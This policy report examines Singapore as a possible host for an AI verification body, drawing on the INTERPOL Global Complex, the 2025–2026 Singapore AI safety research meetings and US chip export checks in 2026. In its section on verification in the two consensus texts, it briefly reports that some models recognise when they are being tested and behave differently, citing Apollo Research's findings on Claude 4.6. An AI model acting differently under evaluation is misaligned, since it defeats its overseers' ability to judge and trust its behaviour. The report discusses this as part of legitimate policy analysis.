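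### How the centre came to Singapore

INTERPOL began working around the clock after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and soon ran out of room in Lyon. From 2003 it rented expensive extra offices nearby. Herko (2023), an Austrian official who worked at the centre from 2014 to 2017, recalls in *The INTERPOL Global Complex for Innovation in Singapore* that INTERPOL failed to raise money for an extension. Members' police budgets ruled out higher dues. The secretariat therefore approached several member countries, and Singapore offered to pay for a new building.

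Shanmugam, the law and home affairs minister, told INTERPOL's General Assembly that his government had "accepted an invitation" from the secretariat (Shanmugam, in *Speech by Kasiviswanathan Shanmugam*). The two accounts are compatible, since in both the secretariat approached Singapore, which offered to provide a building at its own expense. This is weaker evidence of trust in Singapore than Trump and Kim's decision to meet there in 2018.

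A Singaporean, Khoo Boon Hui, was also INTERPOL's president from October 2008 to 2012. He led Singapore's police until February 2010 and then took a senior post in the Ministry of Home Affairs, which paid for the building. In June 2010 INTERPOL's Executive Committee, which the president heads, unanimously endorsed the plan. In INTERPOL's announcement (2010), Khoo called it a "win-win situation" for INTERPOL, Singapore and Asia.

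Khoo was a senior figure on both sides of the deal. There is no sign that he acted improperly. The presidency is unpaid, an American secretary general, Ronald Noble, ran the secretariat, and every member country could vote on the plan. But Khoo's position must have made the discussions easier, and Singapore could not count on the same advantage with a new AI body.

The General Assembly unanimously approved the centre in Doha on 9 November 2010. Shanmugam and Noble signed the headquarters agreement the same day, according to the National Archives of Singapore's *Singapore to house INTERPOL Global Complex* (2010). Khoo said in his speech at the end of the meeting that the vote showed a "desire for innovation" (*Closing remark by Khoo Boon Hui*, 2011).

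The resolution (INTERPOL, 2010) set three conditions. Lyon would remain the permanent seat, members' compulsory dues would not rise to pay for the centre, and INTERPOL would occupy the premises rent-free "for the life of the building". Singapore handed the building over on 30 September 2014 (INTERPOL, 2014). Teo Chee Hean, the deputy prime minister, formally opened it the following April with the speech *The Interpol Global Complex for Innovation (IGCI) Inauguration Ceremony* (2015).

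### Who paid, and what remained unsettled

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *FY2015 Expenditure Estimates* put the project's cost at S$79.8 million, with another S$4.8 million for consultants. The total is about five times what Singapore spent on the Trump–Kim summit. The estimates show no charge for the 0.9-hectare site, which is in an expensive district. Qatar pledged US$2 million.

Herko says that Singapore's original budget was too small for INTERPOL's requirements, so INTERPOL added money and lowered some of its expectations. Companies helped to pay for the computer systems. Members of a verification body should therefore agree on the technical specification before they accept a free building, because an ordinary construction budget is likely to underestimate the cost of secure rooms and specialised equipment.

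INTERPOL owns its headquarters building in Lyon and has a free lease on the land for 99 years from 1985, according to its *Financial Report and Financial Statements 2024*. In Singapore, it has free use of one building for as long as that building lasts, and the resolution includes no commitment to replace it.

The headquarters agreement caused more trouble than the construction. Singapore and INTERPOL soon disagreed over how to interpret its legal provisions. Herko says that meeting INTERPOL's standards would have required difficult changes to Singapore law, and that a few issues remained unresolved. In 2023 he still listed a "profound agreement" on these provisions among the centre's needs.

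Singapore issued an order on INTERPOL's immunities in 2012, so the centre had legal protection and the gap concerned only particular terms. Still, the case is a warning that even a host known for efficiency can leave terms unsettled, since the two sides signed on the day of the vote and discovered their differences afterwards. A police organisation could tolerate this, but a body that held its members' secrets would need to settle every such point before moving in.

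### What the staff do

Most of the centre's work on cybercrime follows the same sequence.

1. A security company or a police force notices an attack and gives INTERPOL technical details, such as the internet addresses of the computers that control it.
2. Analysts in the Cyber Fusion Centre combine these details with reports from other companies and countries. They try to establish which incidents belong together and where the servers and suspects are.
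3. INTERPOL sends its findings to the national bureaus of the countries concerned.
4. Police in each country decide whether to investigate, obtain any warrants they need, and make the arrests and seizures themselves.
5. If a force asks for help, the Digital Forensics Laboratory can help it recover evidence from seized devices. The results may start another investigation.

The centre also trains officers in subjects such as cryptocurrencies, malware and the dark web, which users reach through software that hides their identity. One of INTERPOL's three command centres is in the building. Singapore, Lyon and Buenos Aires each work a day shift, so that together they answer urgent requests at any hour.

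The centre's work on AI concerns its use by police. In 2018 INTERPOL and UNICRI, the UN's crime research institute, held a meeting in Singapore on the opportunities and risks of AI for law enforcement. In 2023 they published a toolkit for police forces that want to use AI responsibly. It includes a questionnaire for assessing risks and a method for judging whether a force is ready to adopt the technology. Police forces use the toolkit voluntarily and assess themselves, rather than having an outside laboratory test their AI.

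### Operation Secure

In *Interpol Global Complex for Innovation's (IGCI) 10th Anniversary Event*, a speech on behalf of Singapore's home affairs ministry, Ngiam (2025) cited Operation Secure as part of the centre's record. The operation ran in the first months of 2025 and targeted infostealers, programs that copy passwords, bank details and similar data from infected computers.

The security companies Group-IB, Kaspersky and Trend Micro helped INTERPOL prepare reports on the servers the criminals were using. INTERPOL passed the reports to police forces in Asia and the Pacific, and 26 countries took part. Hong Kong's police analysed more than 1,700 pieces of intelligence and identified 117 control servers spread across 89 internet service providers.

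The participants took down more than 20,000 malicious addresses and domains, which INTERPOL said covered 79 per cent of the suspicious addresses it had identified. Police seized 41 servers and more than 100 gigabytes of data, and arrested 32 people: 18 in Vietnam, 12 in Sri Lanka and two in Nauru. Authorities then warned over 216,000 victims and possible victims so that they could change their passwords or freeze their accounts.

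These figures come from the participants and measure activity more than effect. Criminals can rent new servers, and INTERPOL did not publish an estimate of how much theft the operation prevented. The figures do show that the centre can turn companies' technical data into police action in many countries at once. The United States, Russia and mainland China were not listed as participants.

### What INTERPOL cannot do

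INTERPOL depends on information that its members and partners choose to send. A country that supplies data to its databases keeps control over that data and can bar particular members from seeing it. If a government doesn't report a crime on its territory, INTERPOL has no right to enter a building there or demand files. An AI inspectorate would need those powers, because the state with the most to hide would be the least likely to volunteer its records.

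Article 3 of INTERPOL's constitution forbids any activity of a "political, military, religious or racial character". The rule lets governments that are hostile to each other cooperate against ordinary criminals, but it excludes much of what an AI agreement would cover. INTERPOL could help police trace a gang that used a stolen model for fraud, but it could not investigate whether an army was training a model its government had promised not to build.

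The centre has also stayed smaller than planned. In 2010, Singapore expected it to have about 300 staff. Herko counted around 125 in 2023, from 45 countries, out of more than 1,000 in INTERPOL's secretariat. In 2019, INTERPOL replaced the directorate that had run the complex with one for technology and innovation, and divided the new directorate's units between Lyon and Singapore.

Herko clearly likes the centre but concludes that the vision of a second headquarters has not been realised. INTERPOL has since agreed with France to expand the Lyon headquarters by 2031, according to Security on Screen's *INTERPOL to expand Lyon General Secretariat headquarters following agreement with France*. Nearly three-quarters of INTERPOL's spending is already in France. INTERPOL will therefore solve the lack of space that brought it to Singapore largely in Lyon. An established seat keeps its senior staff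 and most of its budget, so even a generous host of a second site may end up with a branch office.

### Misuse of notices

INTERPOL's best-known tool is the Red Notice, a request to police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest a person pending extradition. It is not an arrest warrant, and each country decides what legal weight to give it. Members also circulate less formal alerts called diffusions.

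Some governments have used both against critics and exiles. The Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative American think tank, defines abuse as pursuing or harassing someone for any reason other than legitimate law enforcement. Michelle Estlund, an American defence lawyer who wrote *Will Singapore's new INTERPOL complex mean changes for Red Notice activity?* (2011), has accused Russia of abuse, and Brazil, Turkey and Nigeria of using notices against journalists. China obtained a notice against Dolkun Isa, an exiled Uyghur activist. INTERPOL deleted it in 2018.

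INTERPOL replies that it has tightened its checks. Since 2016 a task force has reviewed Red Notice requests before publication, and a commission whose members INTERPOL does not employ can order the deletion of improper data. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, INTERPOL stopped Russia from sending diffusions directly to other members and began checking them first. It did not suspend Russia, although Ukraine had wanted it to.

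Checking requests before publication is a sensible reform, but it is still hard for an office in Lyon to judge a criminal case from papers the accusing government wrote. An AI verification body would have the same problem if members could accuse one another of cheating. It would need its own evidence and a rule against malicious complaints.

### Money from companies and governments

A dispute over private funding disrupted the centre's early work. In 2011 FIFA, football's world governing body, promised INTERPOL €20 million over ten years for a programme against match-fixing. INTERPOL suspended the agreement in June 2015, when FIFA was under investigation for corruption, and later returned €2.9 million in unspent funds. The programme had occupied almost a whole floor of the new building, and several employees lost their jobs two months after the official opening.

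Critics had also objected to a €15 million gift in 2012 from the tobacco company Philip Morris International, because INTERPOL was to spend it on fighting the illegal trade in goods, including cigarettes. INTERPOL adopted stricter rules on partners after the FIFA affair. In 2024 companies gave it €1.45 million, less than 1 per cent of its €216.5 million income.

Companies still matter more than that percentage suggests, because they supply data for the cybercrime work, and INTERPOL could hardly have run Operation Secure without them. Government money also raises questions. In 2024 INTERPOL received €115 million in voluntary funding, in cash and in kind, and €94 million in compulsory dues, according to its *Our funding*. The free building in Singapore is a voluntary contribution in kind.

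Grossman Young's *A New Insight Into INTERPOLs Finances* (2026), a law firm's critique, argues that funders have an "outsized voice" in making the rules. The United Arab Emirates pledged €50 million in 2017, and an Emirati general, Ahmed Naser Al-Raisi, became president in 2021. Security on Screen's *INTERPOL hosts inaugural partners conference focused on global security* reported that Al-Raisi defended voluntary contributions by saying they pay for training and digital tools that benefit police everywhere. Both points can be true, and together they are a reason to fund AI inspections entirely from compulsory dues.

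### American, Russian and Chinese participation

INTERPOL's operation against Simda, a network of more than 770,000 infected computers, is the best evidence that rival powers can work through the centre. INTERPOL announced the operation at the centre's opening in 2015, and INTERPOL Washington's *International Gathering Marks Inauguration of INTERPOL Global Complex for Innovation*, a statement by the American national bureau, listed it among the centre's first results. Microsoft gave INTERPOL data on the infections, and analysts in Singapore mapped them with help from Kaspersky, Trend Micro and a Japanese institute. Police then seized ten control servers in the Netherlands and took down others in the United States, Russia, Luxembourg and Poland. The FBI and the Russian interior ministry's cybercrime department both took part, a year after Russia annexed Crimea.

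INTERPOL was still working with Kaspersky, a Russian company, in 2026, although the United States had banned the company's products from federal computers in 2017 and prohibited new sales to Americans in 2024. Washington has evidently tolerated this in police work, but it would be much less likely to let a Russian or Chinese contractor near a laboratory that held American AI models.

China also takes part. Hong Kong's police have seconded officers to the Singapore centre, according to UNB's *INTERPOL General Assembly*, and were preparing to host the 2026 assembly. But Taiwan has been outside INTERPOL since China joined in 1984, so APEC remains the better precedent for including Taiwan.

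INTERPOL has also been exposed to a member state's pressure on one of its leaders. In September 2018 Meng Hongwei, INTERPOL's president and a Chinese deputy minister, disappeared during a visit to China. China announced that he was under investigation, INTERPOL received his resignation, and a Chinese court later imprisoned him for bribery. Whatever the merits of the charge, a headquarters agreement with France or Singapore could not protect him in China. The director and inspectors of an AI verification body would be just as vulnerable in their home countries.

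No government is known to have pressured Singapore over the centre. Russia put Singapore on a list of "unfriendly" countries in March 2022, after Singapore imposed sanctions over the war in Ukraine, but Russia remained a member of INTERPOL and the centre kept operating.

The information these governments share there is mostly about criminals they all want to catch. Neither Washington nor Moscow lost anything when the other learned where Simda's servers were. An AI testing laboratory would hold material belonging to its members or their leading companies, and each member would want to keep that material from the others. Its location would also matter more. INTERPOL's building stands opposite the American embassy. A police organisation can ignore that, but Chinese negotiators would probably not accept such a site for a laboratory that worked on Chinese models. The laboratory would also have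 to withstand the kind of spying that Russian officers attempted against the OPCW in 2018.

### IMPACT in Malaysia

Malaysia tried to create an international cyber centre a few years before Singapore did. In 2006 its prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, announced what became the International Multilateral Partnership Against Cyber Threats (IMPACT). The Malaysian government gave US$13 million, and the headquarters opened in 2009 in Cyberjaya, a new town south of Kuala Lumpur.

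IMPACT provided much of what Singapore's centre would later offer. Its Global Response Centre collected warnings of attacks, and its staff trained officials from developing countries. Security companies including Kaspersky, Symantec and F-Secure contributed expertise or money. In 2011 IMPACT became a formal partner of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, and it eventually had 152 partner countries.

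IMPACT seems to have faded from view by the second half of the 2010s, with no public quarrel to explain why. Its structure was probably part of the reason. Countries could use its services through the ITU without owning the organisation or owing it annual dues. It probably also mattered that police forces already had INTERPOL. IMPACT's advisory board was full of ministers and company chiefs, who could lend their names but had no duty to keep it going.

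The centre in Singapore has disappointed some of its founders, but it still operates more than a decade after it opened. INTERPOL brought dues-paying members, a network that police used every day and staff it could move from Lyon. Singapore spent several times as much on its building as Malaysia did, but a larger grant would not have given IMPACT those members, that network or those staff.

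## AI safety meetings in Singapore, 2025 and 2026

Singapore's government brought together AI researchers from the United States, China and other countries in April 2025 and again in May 2026. The organiser was the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecommunications and media and promotes the technology industry. Each meeting dealt with AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems reliable and under human control, and produced a list of the problems participants thought most urgent.

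Of the events Singapore has hosted, the AI safety meetings of 2025 and 2026 come closest to the subject of an AI agreement. Staff from the companies that train the most powerful models attended, as did academics who design tests for those models, but nobody there had the authority to commit a government to anything.

### The conference of April 2025

The Singapore Conference on AI, held on 26 April 2025, produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which puts attendance at more than 100 people from 11 countries. Eight academics planned the conference and circulated a draft, which the participants revised over several rounds. Three of the eight worked at American universities, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing, two at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and one in Singapore. Two of the five people who coordinated the writing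 came from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

The American contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The Chinese contributors came from Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. All gave their views "in their individual capacities". Euronews (2025) reported that leaders from 11 countries had attended, but the listed contributors are researchers, company employees and officials, none of them ministers.

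People from the AI safety institutes of Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, the public bodies that test advanced models, attended. The list includes no US federal agency or Chinese ministry, and the only American government office on it belonged to New York City. Researchers are harder to distinguish from officials on the Chinese side because the Academy of Sciences is a state institution. Its scientists could probably not have joined a project that Beijing disliked, but that doesn't mean they spoke for Beijing.

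### The Exchange of May 2026

The second meeting, the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, ran from 17 to 19 May 2026 at a hotel on Sentosa, according to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. Trump and Kim had met on the same island. More than 100 people from 13 countries took part in the exchange, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July.

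The lists of contributors to the two texts differ most on the Chinese side.

| | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American developers | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Chinese research bodies | Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan and Zhejiang universities, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology |
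| Foreign and international public bodies | Safety institutes of Britain, France, Japan and South Korea; the EU AI Office; a Dutch ministry | Safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea; the EU AI Office; India's IT ministry; the UN Development Programme |
| US federal agencies | None | None among the affiliations given |

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is a research institute under China's industry ministry, so its two contributors were probably the closest thing to Chinese officials at either meeting. Huawei's presence is also notable because the United States has restricted US exports to the company since 2019. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, is on neither list.

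Chinese organisations also did more of the work. The steering committee grew from eight people to 14, five of them from organisations in China. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, provided one of the three lead writers and two of the seven members of the secretariat. The other secretariat members were four IMDA officials and one person from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

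An AI agreement's secretariat might look much like a small office where Singapore's civil servants work with Chinese and American colleagues. This office edited a document meant for publication, so it didn't need to be trusted with secrets, and its members did not represent their governments. It still got people from rival companies and countries to agree on a common text, twice in 15 months if the 2025 writing team is counted.

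Singapore had a larger role here than at the Trump–Kim summit, where, according to Lee Hsien Loong, it only poured the tea and coffee. An IMDA official sat on the 2026 steering committee, and others helped write the text. Researchers evidently welcomed this, but governments negotiating limits on their own AI companies might prefer a host that stays out of the drafting.

### What the minister offered

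Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, opened the main conference on 18 May. She called hosting "an honour for us, and we do not take this privilege lightly" (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, 2026).

She said Singapore could not outspend the largest investors in AI and might never control the frontier of the technology, but it could contribute in areas such as governance, cybersecurity and the testing of AI in a complex city. She worried that countries were coming to depend on systems they could not fully inspect, and asked companies to be more open about what their models can do.

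Singapore was offering to convene people and to test products in use. Teo did not propose a permanent institution there or volunteer to guard other countries' models. She said the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA to connect the meeting to the UN's dialogue on AI governance, so Singapore was presenting the Exchange as a contribution to talks held elsewhere.

Singapore also has a commercial motive to keep paying for such meetings. Teo called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition" and hoped that companies choosing where to build research centres would prefer a place with a trustworthy reputation. That motive could become awkward if Singapore hosted inspectors, because the companies it wants to attract would be among those inspected.

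### Verification in the two texts

In the Consensus, "verification" usually means checking that an AI system behaves as its designers intended. The Consensus discusses checking whether a state keeps an agreement mainly in its passages on hardware. Bengio and colleagues describe chips that could support such checks.

1. A trusted component in the chip records who is running what, where and on how much computing power.
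2. It produces an attestation, a statement about the computation that others can check for tampering.
3. The user shares the attestation with a regulator, an auditor or another party to an international agreement.
4. The recipient checks the claim without seeing the model or the data.

In 2025 Song and colleagues wrote that such mechanisms could help verify compliance with international agreements, but that engineers still had to build them and fit them into existing systems. They also discussed hardware that would block or halt jobs that failed authentication. The 2026 passage on hardware focuses on attestation and omits blocking. Attestation alone might be easier to negotiate, since a government would be more willing to let others check a computation on its chips than to let them stop it.

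The 2026 text also classes these mechanisms as an "area of mutual interest", meaning work that competitors can share without losing much. Employees of Huawei, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the text, which is evidence that engineers on both sides think the problem is worth solving. Huawei might still decline to put such mechanisms in its chips, and Beijing might not accept the results.

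Both texts also discuss how to test a model without exposing it. Ideally the tester could not copy the model's parameters, and the developer could not learn which tests the tester ran. Both texts treat secure testing of this general kind as possible, but much of the engineering remains undone. If it worked, members would have less reason to fear spying at a laboratory in Singapore, because the laboratory would hold less worth stealing.

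A laboratory would face other problems in any city. Some models now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues cite the testing organisation Apollo Research, which found this so often in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it did not treat its results as reliable evidence of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a possible barrier to international agreements. An inspector who saw only released products would miss those models.

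### Agreement among researchers

Bengio and colleagues state that the Consensus is "not a policy document". No government signed it, and it has no budget, deadlines or procedure for checking whether anyone does the research. Its contributors did not all agree on which problems should come first.

The paper focuses on this research partly because it is easy to agree on. It argues that sharing much of the research serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". A treaty would cover matters that do affect competition, such as how large a model a company may train or which data centres foreigners may visit. The researchers agree that somebody should study risk thresholds, but they have not agreed on a threshold, and nobody has asked the governments that would have to enforce one.

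The Consensus could still save negotiators time. The Trump–Kim statement did not define denuclearisation or mention inspection. American and Chinese experts have at least begun to describe which dangerous capabilities an AI agreement might cover and how outsiders might test for them. If their governments decided to negotiate, some of these experts would probably advise them.

The closest thing to a commitment was the funding that Teo said had been offered for the Consensus's research priorities. She said the offers encouraged her, but she did not name the donors or the amounts.

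### Testing and standards

Singapore has tested models jointly with other governments' safety institutes, beginning with a 2024 pilot with the United States and Britain. The three teams tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, so nobody had to trust Singapore with anything private. China does not belong to the network of institutes that ran the exercise.

IMDA officials wrote in *Strengthening global AI Safety* that experts from China, India, Japan, South Korea and several Southeast Asian countries joined a looser event in Singapore, a red-teaming challenge. Participants deliberately tried to make models misbehave, to find failures involving Asian languages and values.

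From 20 to 24 April 2026, Singapore hosted a plenary of the committee that writes international AI standards for the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC. The hosts expected more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts, including Americans and Chinese, according to IMDA and Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). It was the committee's first plenary in Southeast Asia.

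Participants in this committee have a more formal status than those at the Exchange, because countries take part through national standards bodies that vote on drafts. But the American member of ISO is a private non-profit, and ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The committee meets twice a year in different places, so Singapore hosted it for only a week.

Singapore used the plenary to promote its own proposal, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would set common methods for red-teaming generative AI and for benchmarking it (scoring systems on fixed sets of tasks). This would make it easier for two laboratories to compare results, which would help a verification body whose members might insist on repeating a test at home before accepting an unwelcome finding.

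Singapore's third project is to accredit companies that test AI. Teo announced the scheme at the Exchange, and Singapore's investment agency reported that the scheme would start by the third quarter of 2026 (EDB, 2026). The AI Verify Foundation, an IMDA subsidiary, runs it. At the end of August the foundation was still inviting expressions of interest, and it is unclear whether the scheme opened on time.

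According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, accreditation will be free and last 12 months. A testing firm must show technical competence, sound finances and a commitment to do business in Singapore. The foundation warns that its approval does not guarantee any AI system's safety and that a test does not cover later changes to the product. The scheme is for companies buying assurance about commercial software, such as tools for hospitals or banks. A verification body would need testers its members had jointly approved, and would have to retest a model whenever it changed.

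### Tegmark's claim about East and West

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, has described Singapore as one of the few countries that get along well with both East and West. He helped plan both meetings and coordinated the writing of the first text, so he knows how Singapore treated its guests but is not impartial.

The guest lists support him on researchers and companies. Chinese participation grew between the two meetings, and the leading American developers came back, apart from xAI. Employees of Huawei and OpenAI now have their names on the same document. Few governments could have arranged that, though it helped that the subject was AI safety and that everyone attended as an expert.

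Tegmark also told Euronews that the Paris AI summit of February 2025 had "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". But the disagreement in Paris was between governments, as the United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. A text by researchers in Singapore could not settle that dispute, and no US federal agency was listed as a contributor in either year.

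The US government's absence may have little to do with Singapore, since an administration sceptical of international AI declarations might have stayed away from a safety conference in any city. China's ministries did not appear either. The governments that took part were mostly American allies, along with the EU and India. Singapore has brought American and Chinese scientists together on AI, but these meetings do not show whether it could do the same with the two countries' officials.

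## Chip exports through Singapore and the US checks of 2026

On 16 November 2026 the United States announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, because it feared that chips sold there were ending up in Chinese hands. The next day Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials check how companies in Singapore were using the chips. The researchers who met on Sentosa in May had discussed chips that might one day report on their own use.

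This is the closest Singapore has come to hosting inspections of AI hardware. But the inspectors would come from the United States, one of the two powers that an AI agreement would have to bind, and they would be enforcing US law.

### The November rule

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries' data centres. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of the chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS (2026) said its new rule would stop companies from using "remote computing arrangements" in third countries to avoid the restrictions.

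Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to move them within those countries. They need no licence if the final recipient or user has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States, but they must then send BIS a monthly report on the parties, product, quantity and destination. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore keep supplying their data centres in Singapore without a licence, while Singaporean and other non-US operators must apply for one.

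BIS will decide licence applications for the five countries case by case. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it will consider how well each country's own export controls work and how closely the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement. Singapore's government therefore has a direct reason to cooperate, since doing so can help its companies get licences. Other countries have better terms. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS will presume approval for the United Arab Emirates.

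The rule's other main controls apply worldwide and concern who uses the chips. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, and a small fraction of what a large AI data centre holds. The same limit applies to access by companies based in Macau and in other countries under an American arms embargo.

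Several details make the limit hard to avoid. BIS adds up the computing power of linked data centres, so splitting a Chinese client's work between two buildings does not avoid the limit. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese parent counts as Chinese, as does a customer from elsewhere that trains models for a Chinese user. A data centre that bought its chips for other clients needs permission if it later takes on Chinese clients above the limit. The rule excludes computing power used only to recommend products or posts, for example on shopping sites and social media, if the supplier files information with BIS.

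Companies do the first checks themselves. BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre vets its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the matter before shipping.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) states that the rule took effect on publication, on 19 November 2026, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the same date. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* said it would apply 90 days after publication. The 90 days come from section 744.24(b)(3), which gives data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

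The rule could still change. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and its legal authority over rented computing power is uncertain. It previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough. BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable".

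The American government is also divided. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this unusual statement as a sign of disagreement between agencies. On the day of the announcement, Trump said that his Treasury and commerce secretaries disagreed about China and that both views were "acceptable". Singapore is therefore adjusting to a policy that could loosen or tighten as relations between Washington and Beijing change.

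### Megaspeed and the server cases

Chip diversion means supplying export-controlled AI chips, or access to them, to users whom the controls exclude. American concern centres on Megaspeed International, a cloud computing firm based in Singapore. It bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres in several South-East Asian countries. American authorities are investigating whether it diverted chips to China, and Singapore is investigating whether it broke Singapore law.

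In February 2025, well before the November rule, Singapore's police and customs began investigating whether several companies, including Megaspeed, had made false declarations when buying servers. Prosecutors charged three men with fraud that month, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about where the goods would go. The police later found that a former Megaspeed executive had knowingly given them inaccurate information. They gave her a stern warning, which in Singapore can take the place of prosecution, and the authorities barred her from returning to the country.

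BIS officials carried out a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed in June 2025, with help from Singapore's government. This type of inspection checks that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. It covered the goods, the documents and whether the company was using the chips as it had declared, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. The findings do not appear to be public.

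On 23 November 2026, 17 months after that visit, the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed and six related companies on its Entity List. Exporters need extra licences to supply listed companies, and BIS usually refuses to grant them. Three of the seven companies are in Singapore, three in Malaysia and one in Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

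The long gap could mean that the inspectors found too little, that the evidence came from elsewhere, or that politics delayed the listing. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, publicly blamed the Commerce Department for the delay. Trump replied that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed it to avoid "a blowup with China". If so, the inspection may have worked well enough and Washington chose not to act on it. Parties to an AI agreement could also choose not to act on an unwelcome report.

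Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complained that the US Department of Justice and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests. The ministry was especially critical over Super Micro, an American server supplier with an office in Singapore. The company is part of the wider investigation into server sales and is also under scrutiny in the United States. Asked on 24 November whether the Americans had done enough, Wong said, "We did ask for some information – not all of it was forthcoming."

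The American agencies may have had good reasons, such as protecting their own cases. Still, the complaint reflects a difficulty for any host. Singapore's police can search an office in Singapore, but they cannot easily find out what a buyer promised an American supplier or where a server went after it reached Malaysia. An AI verification body would have the same problem if it could inspect a data centre but depended on a rival government for the sales records.

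### Who would inspect what

Wong made his offer in Manila after a summit of South-East Asian leaders with Trump. "We can facilitate checks by the US government," he said, as quoted in The Standard's *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026). He also said Singapore was not there to "implement or enforce the export controls of other countries", according to CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed*. A week later, in Canberra, he described the plan as "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement".

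The distinction matters to Singapore because using its own customs officers to enforce American controls would mean applying one great power's sanctions against the other. It can say that it is only protecting its reputation as an honest place to trade if it lets American officials in instead. The checks now taking place or under discussion are based on different laws.

| Check | Who carries it out | What it covers | Legal basis |
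|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed inspection, June 2025 | BIS officials, with Singapore's help | Goods, documents and declared use | American export rules, with Singapore's consent |
| Server investigations since February 2025 | Singapore's police and customs | Possible false declarations | Singapore law |
| Customer checks | Exporters and data centre operators | Who owns the customers and what they use | American export rules, wherever the data centre is |
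| The "mechanism" Wong described | American officials, with Singapore sharing information | Unsettled | Unsettled |

American officials can enter a company's building in Singapore only with the government's consent and, unless Singapore's authorities use their own powers, the company's. But BIS can refuse a company the chips it needs or put it on the Entity List, so few companies that depend on American hardware would turn inspectors away.

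Data centre operators might still worry about what the inspectors would find. If BIS is right that its 2023 rules already covered rentals, a data centre that opens its customer records could hand over evidence of years of violations. An international inspector who checked only present compliance and had no power to punish would worry them less.

The two governments had publicly agreed on little by 1 December. Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital development minister, met Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, on 17 November. Singapore said it would follow up on practical arrangements so that its companies could keep their access to American technology. In late November the deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said the government was reviewing its own regulations and monitoring. Neither government appears to have published terms for the checks, so it is unclear how much notice American officials must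 give, whether Singaporean officials would accompany them, what records they could copy and whether American prosecutors could use the results.

On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, said, "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres," according to CNA's *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*. He said the State Department was proud of its work with Singapore's government, but left questions about investigations to the Commerce and Justice departments. His praise was welcome in Singapore, but the country remained on the list of five.

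Washington could also learn only part of what it wants to know from inspections in Singapore. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, but companies used only 1 per cent of the chips there. Wong said that most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never entered the country or went straight on to somewhere else. Of the chips that stayed, he said, "We know exactly how they are deployed." A week later he admitted that Singapore lacked full information on where the others ended up, and those are the most likely to be diverted.

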